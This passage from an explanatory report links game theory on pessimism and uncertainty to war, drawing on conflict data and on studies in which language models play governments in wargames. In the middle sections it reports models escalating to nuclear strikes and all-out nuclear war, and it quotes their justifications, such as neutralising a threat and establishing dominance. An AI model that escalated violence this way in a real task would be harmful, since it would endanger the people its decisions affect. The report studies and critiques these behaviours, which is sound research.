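| Reset a machine completely | 41.9% | 33.4% |

The pessimistic defender relied more on resetting machines, the action with the largest penalty. A reset removes an intruder but is wasted if the alarm was false.

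The damage seems to have happened during training. A defender that faced an all-seeing attacker lost so often that it learned to limit its losses and stopped exploring ways to win. Longer training, up to 10,000 games, made its test results even worse. A better learning algorithm might prevent some of this damage, but it couldn't recover the expected value that a maximin player gives up.

In a further test, the attackers could be pessimistic too. They combined their usual choice of action with one suited to a passive defender and one suited to an all-seeing defender. The weights on these choices were much like those on the best and worst outcomes in the peace-making game, and the attackers shifted them as they saw the defender react. This rule slightly or moderately lowered the attacker's typical reward in three of the four pairings of attacker and defender.

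The study shows that a program can learn to overreact by training against an opponent stronger than the ones it will meet. The simulation can't show whether suspicion starts fights, because the attacker is always hostile and no agent has to guess whether its opponent is.

### Language models as governments

Large language models can explain their choices in words, so researchers can look for fear in what they write. In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes.

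The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and added up each country's scores for each day. They tested five models in three situations and ran ten simulations of each combination. The table shows the results for the neutral situation, which began without any attack.

| Model | Average daily score per country | Share of actions that were nuclear escalation |
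|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, although disarmament was available and improved other measures, such as political stability.

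The explanations mix fear with ambition. Before one nuclear strike, GPT-3.5 wrote that a neighbour's new nuclear weapons threatened its country's security. The stated purpose of the strike was to "neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region". This combines a motive for preemption with an expected gain, and we can't tell from it which one mattered. The instructions gave some countries the aim of changing the world order, so part of the ambition came from the researchers.

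Rivera and colleagues asked the models for reasoning and actions but not for forecasts, so a model that wrote about threats may have expected an attack or may have been repeating the way governments usually justify force. The researchers suggest that the models learned a bias from writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down, but they did not test this.

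### What the models predicted

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, did ask for forecasts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. All three models now have successors. Nine games had no announced deadline, and the other twelve had a limit of 12 to 20 turns.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1000, with limited nuclear use at 450, but didn't show the models the scores.

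At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war (1000) occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose actions worth 725 and 950, which the simulation's random accidents raised to 1000.

The table compares each model's forecasts with what its rivals did.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | Average size of forecast error | Average direction of error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
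|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |

Gemini predicted more aggression than it met and was the only model to choose all-out war. GPT-5.2 predicted less than it met and reached nuclear use least often. Both results are consistent with pessimistic forecasts leading to escalation, but Claude reached nuclear use most often with almost unbiased forecasts, so the models didn't need to overestimate their rivals to escalate. Three models are also too few to establish a link, especially as they faced different opponents and different mixes of situations.

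The averages hide some large underestimates. When Gemini underestimated a rival, it was off by an average of 179 points, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fully mobilise its conventional forces (100 points), but GPT-5.2's action that turn, combined with an accident, led to all-out nuclear war. For most of that game, GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini took this as a sign that it was bluffing.

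The scale makes some mistakes look small. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it is within 50 points, but all the conventional actions lie between 3 and 100. A forecast of military exercises (40) therefore counts as accurate even if the rival launches a full-scale assault (80). On this measure, between 51 and 66 per cent of each model's forecasts were accurate.

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't rule out intention pessimism, because each model had to name only one action, presumably the one it thought most likely. As in the peace-making game, a player can expect the right action and still give too much weight to the chance of being wrong. To detect this, a researcher would need the probabilities the model assigns to several actions, and would have to check whether its choice makes sense given them. Payne recorded only a confidence level of high, medium or low. But the data include the forecast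 and the action for every turn, so a researcher could at least check whether a model escalated more when it expected more aggression.

### Escalation that pays

The models forecast what their rivals would do but made no comparable estimate of what they would gain from their own actions. The clearest evidence about expected gains is indirect. After 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the rival became less aggressive on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. If the models escalated because they expected rivals to back down, they were usually wrong.

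However, the models that escalated were not necessarily overrating the gains. Under the simulation's rules, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead wins the game. Escalation could therefore help a side win even if its rival never backed down. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models.

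With deadlines, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, it reached 450 or higher in every game instead of 17 per cent of them, and it won six games out of eight. On the last turn of one game that it was losing, it chose limited nuclear use because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", while acknowledging that the strike might invite retaliation. In the terms of the conflict game, the deadline lowered the payoff to dove, so hawk became more attractive with no change in what the model believed about its rival. The choice reflected neither fear of an imminent attack nor confidence that a strike would go well. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, though, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone caused the change.

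Claude similarly explained one large escalation by writing that it was going well above the action it expected from its rival because its own territorial and military position was catastrophic. It was responding to its losing position as much as to the move it feared from its rival.

One storyline does give each side an explicit reason to fear attack. Each is told that the other is preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation means annihilation. Gemini accepted the warning and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. In another game, Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Claude seems to have been less pessimistic about its opponent's intentions, because it discounted a warning that Gemini accepted. But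 the warning raises the expected gain from attacking first as well as the fear of being attacked, and the two models faced different opponents.

### When attack is both safest and most profitable

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game, with 320 runs. In each period, two copies of a model choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a peaceful neighbour, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. The games last up to ten periods, but in the basic version the models don't know this. The other versions add a third player, reveal the number of periods, or let the players send messages.

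| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Basic | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Known to last ten periods | 100% |
| With messages | 42.5% |

Across all versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 85 per cent of Gemini's, 75 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's and 33 per cent of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet's games never ended in war in the basic version or the one with messages, but always did in the version with a known number of periods.

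GPT-5 justified attacking in the first period as the maximin choice, because it rules out the worst outcome. That reasoning sounds like intention pessimism, but a player with no fear would also attack in a single round. Attacking is then the better reply even to a peaceful neighbour, as it is for any dominant strategy hawk. Only the prospect of many more peaceful periods gives a player a reason to wait. An attack could therefore come from fear of the neighbour, a wish to exploit it, or putting little value on future peace.

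A small change to the payoffs would separate the motives for attacking. If attacking a peaceful neighbour gave a lower payoff than mutual peace, as in the stag hunt, a model that understood the payoffs would have no reason to attack except fear. Kuusela and Roy's civilisations already meet this condition when attacking subtracts 0.1 from their payoff.

Chupilkin also sorted the models' private explanations by their main argument. In the basic version, 28 per cent were about precaution or preemption, and 51 per cent were about cooperating because the game might continue. These shares are a limited guide to why wars began, because a peaceful game produces 20 explanations, one per player in each of ten periods, while a war in the first period produces only two. Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period, so about five in six explanations come from games in which nobody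 attacked. The share for precaution would probably be higher among decisions to attack alone. Even then, as Chupilkin points out, the explanations are generated text and not direct evidence of a stable state of mind.

The drop in wars with messages is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of it apparently arose before anyone had read a message. By Chupilkin's account, players see each other's messages only in later periods, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period. In the basic version, 51 of the 80 games had ended in war by the end of that period. Some players did reassure each other or propose rules, such as announcing an attack one turn ahead, but this cheap talk can explain little of the drop. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the models more willing to wait, or perhaps the mention of messages in the instructions made the game seem more cooperative.

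### Whether training made the difference

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Payne suggests that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that deadline pressure overcame this reluctance. This explanation is plausible, but Payne used finished models whose makers had trained them in different ways, and had no version of GPT-5.2 without RLHF for comparison.

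Rivera and colleagues came closer, because they tested GPT-4-Base, which had not been through RLHF. It escalated to nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions in the neutral situation, while GPT-4 never did. Its justification for one nuclear attack was mainly that its country had the weapons, rather than fear or expected gains. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers gave GPT-4-Base a shorter prompt that left out the record of past actions, and a model without RLHF is also worse at following instructions. GPT-3.5, which went through RLHF, had a slightly higher average escalation score than GPT-4-Base, so RLHF may do more to prevent the most extreme actions than to reduce escalation in general.

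None of the language-model studies covered here varied only the training method. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, which is a kind of behaviour regularisation, but no study changed the strength of such a penalty or trained a model with the conservative value estimates used in offline learning. Galinkin and colleagues trained their network defenders against different opponents but used the same training method. To find out which kind of pessimism a training method produces, researchers could train copies of one model with different methods and have each copy estimate both the chance of an attack and the payoff to its own actions before it chooses.

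## States that are unsure how a war would end

A government considering war has to estimate how the war would end, usually from very little evidence. Past wars are few, and each involved different armies, terrain and allies. An offline learner with so few records would lower its payoff estimates. Data on past conflicts give some idea of whether states do the same.

### Miscalculation or caution

Scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over a war's outcome makes war more likely. Some think it does, because the harder a war is to forecast, the more likely it is that some government will expect too much from it and attack. Others think it makes governments more cautious, because a government that can't tell whether it would win has a reason to hold back. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states are prudent on average, though some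 may be reckless.

Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* explains the reasoning, which is mostly about third parties. If one state is far stronger than all the others, nobody who joins the war can change the result, so that state can attack with confidence. If several states are about equally strong, any of them could turn a victory into a defeat, and the attacker can't easily predict what they will do.

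Suppose state A has a strength of 5, state B has 3, and a third state might join either side. If the third state has a strength of 1, A's side will have between 56 and 67 per cent of the total. If it has a strength of 4, the range is 42 to 75 per cent. A comparison of A and B alone would miss this difference, so Bas and Schub reject older measures such as the relative strength of the two opponents. Their own measure works for any number of states and gives more weight to powerful ones. A regional version divides the world into five regions and counts the states in the region, the major powers and any state that borders either opponent. Both versions measure uncertainty about the payoff of fighting and include nothing about whether the opponent intends to attack.

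Bas and Schub compared these measures with the Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, which covers threats and shows of force as well as wars. They looked at the year in which each conflict began and controlled for distance, type of government, rivalry, alliances and shared borders. In a representative result, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. In a model of yearly totals, the same change cut the expected number of conflicts from about 11 to less than 1. Greater regional uncertainty cut the yearly number of regional conflicts to about a quarter of what it was, but in some models its effect on the probability of a conflict was not statistically significant.

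The estimates are fairly consistent in direction but vary widely in size. One is a drop of about a third, and another is a drop of more than nine tenths. The world's distribution of power also changes slowly, so periods of high uncertainty may have differed in other ways, such as the presence of nuclear weapons, and the controls mostly describe pairs of states rather than periods.

Prudence doesn't have to come from own-value pessimism either. A war that draws in more states is probably more damaging, so even a government that acted on its best guess would be less willing to start one. Ordinary dislike of risk would have the same effect. The data record whether a conflict began but not what the leaders expected to gain, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

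Some evidence points the other way. According to Chicago Policy Review, scholars had until recently agreed that two evenly matched states, each unsure of winning, were more likely to fight. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* studies rivalries between 1920 and 2001 and changes in the domestic coalitions that keep leaders in power. After such a change, outsiders may doubt whether a country will still support its allies. Conflict between two rivals became more likely when the change took place in a country allied with only one of them, and the effect was strongest if that country was not a democracy. The doubt here is about a third party's intentions, not the opponent's. The finding may be compatible with Bas and Schub's. Doubt about one side's ally makes attacking that side look less risky, whereas Bas and Schub's measure is high when outsiders could change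 the outcome in either side's favor.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that if uncertainty is central to why wars happen, the outbreak of war is partly random. If so, a theory may be able to predict only how often wars start, not which disputes will lead to one.

### When both sides expect to win

Two sides are mutually optimistic when their expectations of victory can't both be right. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Each will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 60, so no division of the prize satisfies both. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) gives an example from 1914, when Russia's French allies and its German enemies both celebrated the news that Russia was mobilising. Debs also points out that it isn't obvious how rational enemies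 could both stay optimistic, because if a country attacks only when it has good news about its own strength, its eagerness should make the enemy less confident.

Bas and Schub studied secret alliances in another 2016 paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*. Each government counts its own secret allies but not its rival's, so even careful estimates of their own chances of victory can add up to more than 1. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, mutual optimism raised the probability of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent. These governments are wrong about their opponent's strength and may not feel uncertain at all. That could explain why Bas and Schub found fewer conflicts where everyone could see that the outcome was in doubt, and more where each side had information that the other lacked.

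Wars can happen without mutual optimism. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which every country expects less from war than from peace, and war is still likely. Each country has a one-in-three chance of having a military weakness, and knows only whether it has one itself. A country without the weakness beats one that has it 65 per cent of the time, and in all other wars each side has an even chance of winning. Peace gives each side 50, victory is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins.

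A country without the weakness wins 55 per cent of its wars on average, so war is worth 45 to it and it prefers peace. But if it expects every opponent without the weakness to attack, its own choice matters only against an opponent with the weakness, because the others will go to war with it whatever it does. Attacking an opponent with the weakness is worth 55, so it attacks. If both countries reason this way, war breaks out eight times in nine, though peace is also an equilibrium. Striking first brings no advantage in this game, so these attacks are not preemptive.

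Fey and Ramsay call these countries pessimistic, but the countries' estimates are accurate. Real own-value pessimism would prevent the war. If one country lowered its estimate of an attack's value by a little more than 5, it would never attack. The other country's choice would then matter against every type of opponent, so war would be worth only 45 to it, and it would not attack either.

The risk of war also depends on what the sides are unsure about. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay show that doubt about the other side's costs of war is fairly harmless. If both sides agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a 60–40 split is better than war for both, however much or little each would suffer. Doubt about strength is harder to settle, because a strong state wants more than a weak one and a weak state can pretend to be strong. When the sides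 have this kind of doubt and the costs of war are low, no bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements can rule out war.

### Leaders who are too certain

Debs (2024) recalls that in February 2022 most analysts predicted Russia would quickly defeat Ukraine, which had about a fifth of Russia's material capabilities, but it did not. Overprecision means being more certain than one's information allows. It differs from optimism because a leader's best guess can be right and still be held with too much confidence.

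An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Two countries have 100 units to divide, and a war would destroy 20 of them. The rival accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects from fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30. A leader who knows this range does best by offering 30, which the rival always accepts. A leader who is wrongly sure that the figure lies between 18 and 22 offers 22, and the rival goes to war 40 per cent of the time. Both leaders have the same best guess, 20. If spies really had narrowed the range to between 18 and 22, the rival would always have accepted 22.

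In *Are You Certain?*, Schub therefore expects certainty about an opponent's military strength to promote peace if the evidence justifies it and to raise the risk of war otherwise. The study covers 44 Cold War occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency through Ford's, when the United States could have used force. Schub measured certainty by applying a word list to about 850 texts from declassified documents. In the same crisis, State Department officials tended to express more uncertainty than other advisers. As predicted, certainty was more strongly linked to conflict when the State Department was less involved and when the president had no combat experience.

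Both results were statistically significant, but 44 cases are few for a model with two such interactions and six control variables. The comparison of combat experience rests on only five presidents. The State Department result could also reflect reverse causation, since a president who has already decided to fight may leave the diplomats out.

There is better evidence that overprecision is common. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability estimates made by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 or 58 per cent of the time. About two thirds of the officials whose accuracy Friedman scored would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Two minutes of reading about this bias improved scores,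 but the average was still worse than answering 50 per cent throughout.

These were quick answers to survey questions, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the uncertainty was about facts, not about any opponent's strength or intentions, and officials may take more care over a real war. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Menuet and Sekeris show in *Uncertainty, Overconfidence, and War*, using a model of a drawn-out fight, that overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

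Overprecision is a problem for cautious decision rules too. A leader who ranks actions by their lower confidence bounds can still deduct too little from the value of an attack if the confidence intervals are too narrow.

### A government that prefers to risk war

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) describes a case in which greater uncertainty makes war more likely even though nobody is biased. A government offers rebels a share of the country's resources. A chance event then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and both sides see the result. Either side can now reject the division and fight, and the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. The uncertainty is about how strong the rebels will be, and the rebels know no more about this than the government does when it makes its offer.

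The table applies Taylor's equations to invented numbers. The government starts out three times as strong as the rebels, and a war destroys 30 per cent of the resources.

| | Less uncertainty | More uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels' chance of winning, once known | 14% to 40% | 10% to 50% |
| Smallest offer that guarantees peace | 28% | 35% |
| Offer that is best for the government | 28% | 28% |
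| Probability of war | 0% | 19% |
| Government's expected payoff | 72.0% | 65.8% |

To guarantee peace, the government has to offer enough to satisfy the rebels at their strongest. As uncertainty grows, this becomes expensive, and the government wastes most of the money because the rebels usually turn out weaker and would have accepted less. In the second column, the government does better by offering 28 per cent and accepting some risk of war. With slightly more uncertainty, no division could guarantee peace.

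The switch depends on the numbers. If the two sides had started equally strong, with everything else unchanged, the government would have guaranteed peace whenever it could. Taylor's result doesn't contradict Bas and Schub's, because their states must decide whether to fight while the outcome is in doubt, whereas Taylor's rebels already know how strong they are.

Taylor's government maximises expected value, but a small amount of pessimism would change its choice. If it offers 35 per cent, it keeps 65 per cent for certain, only 0.8 points less than it expects from gambling. The worst result of the gamble is a war against the rebels at their strongest, which is worth 35 per cent to the government. If it used the weights from the peace-making game and put just 3 per cent on that outcome, it would make the offer. In this model it makes no difference whether the government is pessimistic about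 its own payoff or about the rebels' strength.

### What carries over to learning programs

A government that is unsure how a war would end can send spies, open talks or wait, so its restraint may only be a pause while it learns more. An offline learner learns from a fixed dataset, so it stays cautious until somebody adds data or changes its penalty for uncertainty. Governments also create uncertainty for each other. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows that states can have an incentive to keep rivals guessing about their military capacity, even though this risks war. An offline learner's doubts usually come from gaps in its data, not from anyone trying to mislead it.

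States also bargain, so a cautious government can raise its offer instead of choosing between war and the existing terms. A program that can play only hawk or dove cannot do this, although one trained on recorded negotiations could. The size of the effect Bas and Schub found therefore does not show how strongly a penalty would restrain a program.

The comparison is closest in which situations the evidence covers. A state at peace has to guess about war, like the earlier learner with mostly peaceful records. Bas and Schub counted only the beginnings of conflicts, so their evidence is mostly about states at peace. To find out whether the same caution prolongs wars, researchers would need data on whether states fight longer when they are less sure what peace would bring.

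## Both kinds of pessimism at once in the conflict game

A government that doubts its own war plans may also suspect its neighbour. If the conflict is a stag hunt and the government's records contain few attacks, the doubt discourages it from attacking, while the suspicion encourages it to attack. We can find out which effect is stronger by adding both to the version of the game in which neither side knows the other's cost of attacking.

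### One cutoff for both

As before, costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and players with a cost below a cutoff x attack, so the true probability of an attack is x/10. Let b be how much more players deduct from hawk than from dove. It is positive if their records contain few attacks, and negative if they contain few peaceful moves. Let e be the extra weight players put on an attack by the other side (γ in the peace-making game), which raises its probability from p to p + e(1 − p) in their estimate.

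A player whose cost is exactly x is indifferent between the two actions, so

x = m − b + [e + (1 − e)x/10](d − m).

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = [m − b + e(d − m)] / [1 − (1 − e)(d − m)/10].

When b and e are zero, this is the cutoff that Baliga and Sjöström derived. The rest of the formula is this reference's extension of their model. The extension assumes that the two sides have the same b and e, that both know this, and that they play only once. The table shows the probability that a player attacks.

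| | Stag hunt (m = 2, d = 6) | Chicken (m = 6, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 33% | 43% |
| Hawk marked down (b = 1) | 17% | 36% |
| Dove marked down (b = −1) | 50% | 50% |
| Suspicion only (e = 0.25) | 43% | 38% |
| b = 1 and e = 0.25 | 29% | 31% |
| b = −1 and e = 0.25 | 57% | 46% |

A deduction of 1 from hawk lowers the cutoff by 1.67 in the stag hunt but by only 0.71 in chicken. The effect is larger in the stag hunt because each side's restraint also reassures the other, while in chicken it tempts the other to attack.

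A deduction of 2 would end all attacks in the stag hunt if nobody were suspicious. No player would then want to attack a neighbour that was sure to be peaceful, so no player would have reason to fear an attack. With e = 0.25, however, 14 per cent of players would still attack.

Own-value pessimism can prevent the Hobbesian trap described earlier, in which everyone attacked (m = 0.1, d = 6, maximum cost 5). The formula for x doesn't apply there, because costs vary too little to guarantee a single equilibrium, but we can work out the best responses directly. If both sides deduct more than 1 from the payoff to hawk, the only equilibrium is for nobody to attack. If they deduct between 0.1 and 1, universal peace and universal attack are both equilibria. Suspicion partly reverses the effect of own-value pessimism, so that with b = 1.5 and e = 0.25, 13 per cent of players attack.

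### When the net effect changes sign

Let p₀ be the probability of an attack without any pessimism. Adding both kinds makes attacks more likely exactly when

e(1 − p₀)(d − m) > b.

The left side is how much suspicion raises the highest cost at which attacking seems worthwhile, and the right side is how much the deduction lowers it. In the stag hunt, p₀ is one third, so the left side is about 2.67e. With b = 1, the two effects cancel at e = 0.375. In chicken, the left side is about −2.29e, so suspicion always discourages attacking. If b = −1, suspicion cancels the bias against dove at about e = 0.44.

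| | Few records of hawk (b > 0) | Few records of dove (b < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | More attacks only if 2.67e is above b | More attacks |
| Chicken | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks only if 2.29e is above −b |

In two of the four cases, we can predict the direction from the game and the action that the records cover poorly. In the other two, we also have to compare the sizes of the two pessimisms, which is hard because b is an amount of payoff and e is a share of probability. If we doubled every payoff and cost in the stag hunt but left b at 1, suspicion would start to outweigh the deduction at e = 0.19 instead of 0.375.

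The two sides may not be playing the same game. Suppose side A has the payoffs of the stag hunt and side B has those of chicken, which is a little like the pattern Jaeger and Paserman found between Israelis and Palestinians. Without pessimism, A attacks 38 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. If both have e = 0.25, A's rate rises to 41 per cent and B's falls to 38 per cent.

It also matters what a side is pessimistic about. In the bargaining game of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström let a challenger claim as much territory as the other side would give up to avoid a war. If the cost of war rises for both sides, each will give up more, so a challenge brings a larger gain. They prove that for evenly matched sides, a higher cost of war therefore makes conflict more likely, as long as that cost and the first-mover advantage are both small. Two governments that overestimated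 the cost of war, and knew this about each other, would behave as if the cost really were higher, so their pessimism about fighting would make it more tempting to challenge.

### Caution on one side only

Now suppose only one side deducts 1 from hawk, the other side knows this, and neither is suspicious. The payoffs in the table are true averages over all possible costs, without the deduction.

| | Stag hunt: cautious side | Stag hunt: other side | Chicken: cautious side | Chicken: other side |
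|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks if neither is cautious | 33% | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Attacks if one is cautious | 21% | 29% | 31% | 48% |
| Payoff if neither is cautious | −1.44 | −1.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Payoff if one is cautious | −1.27 | −0.88 | −0.16 | 0.51 |

In the stag hunt, one side's caution reassures the other, and both gain. In chicken, the other side exploits that caution by attacking more often, which leaves the cautious side worse off even though the chance that neither attacks rises slightly, from 33 to 36 per cent. Caution in chicken benefits a player only if the other side is cautious too, in which case each would get an average payoff of 0.28.

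These results depend on the other side knowing about the caution. If it doesn't know, it attacks as often as before. The cautious side's payoff in chicken then falls only to 0.01, but in the stag hunt it falls to −1.49 instead of rising. A cautious government would therefore want to advertise its caution in a stag hunt and hide it in chicken. Baliga and Sjöström similarly conclude that a side investing before a conflict usually benefits from looking softer under strategic complements and tougher under strategic substitutes.

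Schipper (2020), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, studies which attitudes towards opponents would spread if players copied whoever did best. In one example, two players each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. A pessimist fears a large demand and so asks for little. A bolder rival who asks for more never gets less than the pessimist, because if their demands are too large, both get nothing. Schipper finds that optimism gives an advantage in a broad class of games with strategic substitutes, and pessimism in a similar class with strategic complements.

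Pessimism gives a player an advantage over the other player, so it can spread even if it harms everyone. In the stag hunt, if one side has e = 0.25 and the other knows it, the suspicious side averages −1.61 and the other −1.79. Each would get −1.44 without suspicion. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) instead looks for biases that are useful to players in equilibrium. It finds mostly wishful thinking under both complements and substitutes, and pessimism where one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to do the opposite.

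### More than one round

Players who expect to meet again have better reasons to hold back than a lack of data. Baliga and Sjöström extend their bargaining game to two rounds, and a side that loses territory in the first becomes more aggressive in the second. In their example, players who ignore the future each challenge 20 per cent of the time in the first round. Players who care about both rounds equally never challenge in the first round, and challenge 20 per cent of the time in the second. The prospect of retaliation lowers the expected payoff from playing hawk, as a pessimistic deduction would, but the lower estimate is accurate. This restraint can fail if a strong side starts with very little territory.

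*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a conflict that two sides gradually escalate until one concedes or a disaster occurs. Both sides get 0 in a disaster. Otherwise, the side that concedes gets 1 and the winner gets 1 + v. If both sides put the same value on v, the chance of avoiding disaster is 2/(2 + v). If both lower their estimate of v from 1 to 0.5, that chance rises from 67 to 80 per cent.

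In the conflict game, the effect of pessimism about payoffs depends on which option the players mark down. Suppose v is 0.5 and both sides halve their estimate of the payoff from conceding but still expect 1.5 from winning. Winning now looks worth three times as much as conceding, as it would if v were 2, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Suspicion of the other side, however, encourages concessions. The worst opponent never gives in, and holding out against it only adds danger, so a maximin player would concede at once.

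Programs that learn by playing each other face a further problem, because each one's experiments look like betrayal to the other. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study this in a repeated stag hunt in which hunting hare always gives the same payoff. They prove that an agent averse to variation in its own payoffs needs more trust in its partner before it will hunt stag. For example, if an agent would otherwise need its partner to cooperate at least half the time, deducting a fifth of the standard deviation from each action's average payoff raises that threshold to about 60 per cent. Peace (hunting stag) is the uncertain action here, so b is negative.

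They make the agent cautious about changing its policy by multiplying each learning step by 1/(1 + βσ²), where σ² measures how unpredictable the partner is and β sets the strength of the caution. With β = 4, the agent halves its steps if the partner cooperates half the time, but shortens them by only 16 per cent if the partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time. In tests with very erratic partners, agents trained this way kept cooperating almost all the time, while ordinary learners stopped. The method failed when the partner's behaviour changed too drastically.

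Risk aversion does offer some protection against a partner's mistakes. In the stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20 as a team, while the least risk-averse earned about 60. But when the researchers made a partner's play less reliable, the risk-averse agents kept most of their return, while the others lost much of theirs.

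### Beliefs that the two sides don't share

The formula for x assumes that each side knows how pessimistic the other is. If both sides have b = 1 but each thinks the other has no pessimism, they attack 23 per cent of the time in the stag hunt instead of 17 per cent, because neither is reassured by knowing that the other is pessimistic. The net effect still changes sign at e = 0.375, because the two kinds of pessimism cancel there and neither side's behaviour changes.

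Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, drops the assumption of shared beliefs in a prisoner's dilemma between players who care somewhat about each other's payoffs. Each player has their own, possibly wrong, belief about how altruistic the other is. The results depend on whether the fear of being exploited is greater than the temptation to exploit. In the conflict game, fear is d − c and temptation is m − c, so fear is greater exactly when d > m. Everyone cooperating and nobody cooperating can then both be equilibria, even if the players' beliefs about each other's altruism are the same and correct.

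Hashidate's players may also doubt their own beliefs. The less confident a player is, the more weight it gives to the possibility that the other will defect. Below a certain level of confidence, the player stops cooperating, even if its original belief was correct and favoured cooperation. Pessimism about the other player's intentions can therefore come from doubt about one's own judgement, without any sign of hostility from the other player.

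How large e is for real people is uncertain. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) put 1,500 people in Spain into groups of five. Each group could protect its money from a thief if its members contributed enough. Some participants knew the exact odds, and others knew only a range for the chance of theft, the amount needed, or both. If people assumed the worst case, those who knew only ranges for both should have contributed the most, but average contributions were the same in every version.

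Risk-averse participants contributed less and expected others to contribute less. Risk aversion is not the same as pessimism, but the link suggests that b and e, which the formula treats as independent, may rise together in people.

### Deductions that shrink

The balance between the two pessimisms can change as records accumulate, because only the deduction shrinks. Suppose e stays at 0.25, and both sides in the stag hunt have plenty of records of dove and deduct 2/√n from hawk, where n is the number of hawk records.

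| Hawk records | Deduction from hawk | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 29% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 40% |

With fewer than nine hawk records, these players are more peaceful than players without any pessimism, and with more than nine they are more aggressive. The two pessimisms together would therefore appear to restrain players tested after four attacks but make them more aggressive if tested after a hundred, even though neither the neighbour nor the true payoffs had changed. If experience also reduced suspicion, as Eichberger and colleagues suspect, attacks might return to 33 per cent instead.

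More data also makes estimates more accurate. Sorokin and Winter prove that disaster becomes less likely in their escalation game if both sides learn more about what winning is worth to them. If that value can be anything from 0 to 10, the chance of avoiding disaster is 29 per cent when neither side knows its own value and 53 per cent when both do. If neither knows but both halve their estimates, the chance is 44 per cent, so information helps more than pessimism. If the value can only be between 0 and 1, the chance is 80 per cent when neither knows, 87 per cent when both do and 89 per cent with halved estimates, so pessimism helps slightly more. If the two sides started out alike, a small improvement in only one side's information helps half as much as the same improvement in both. If they didn't, it can make disaster more likely.

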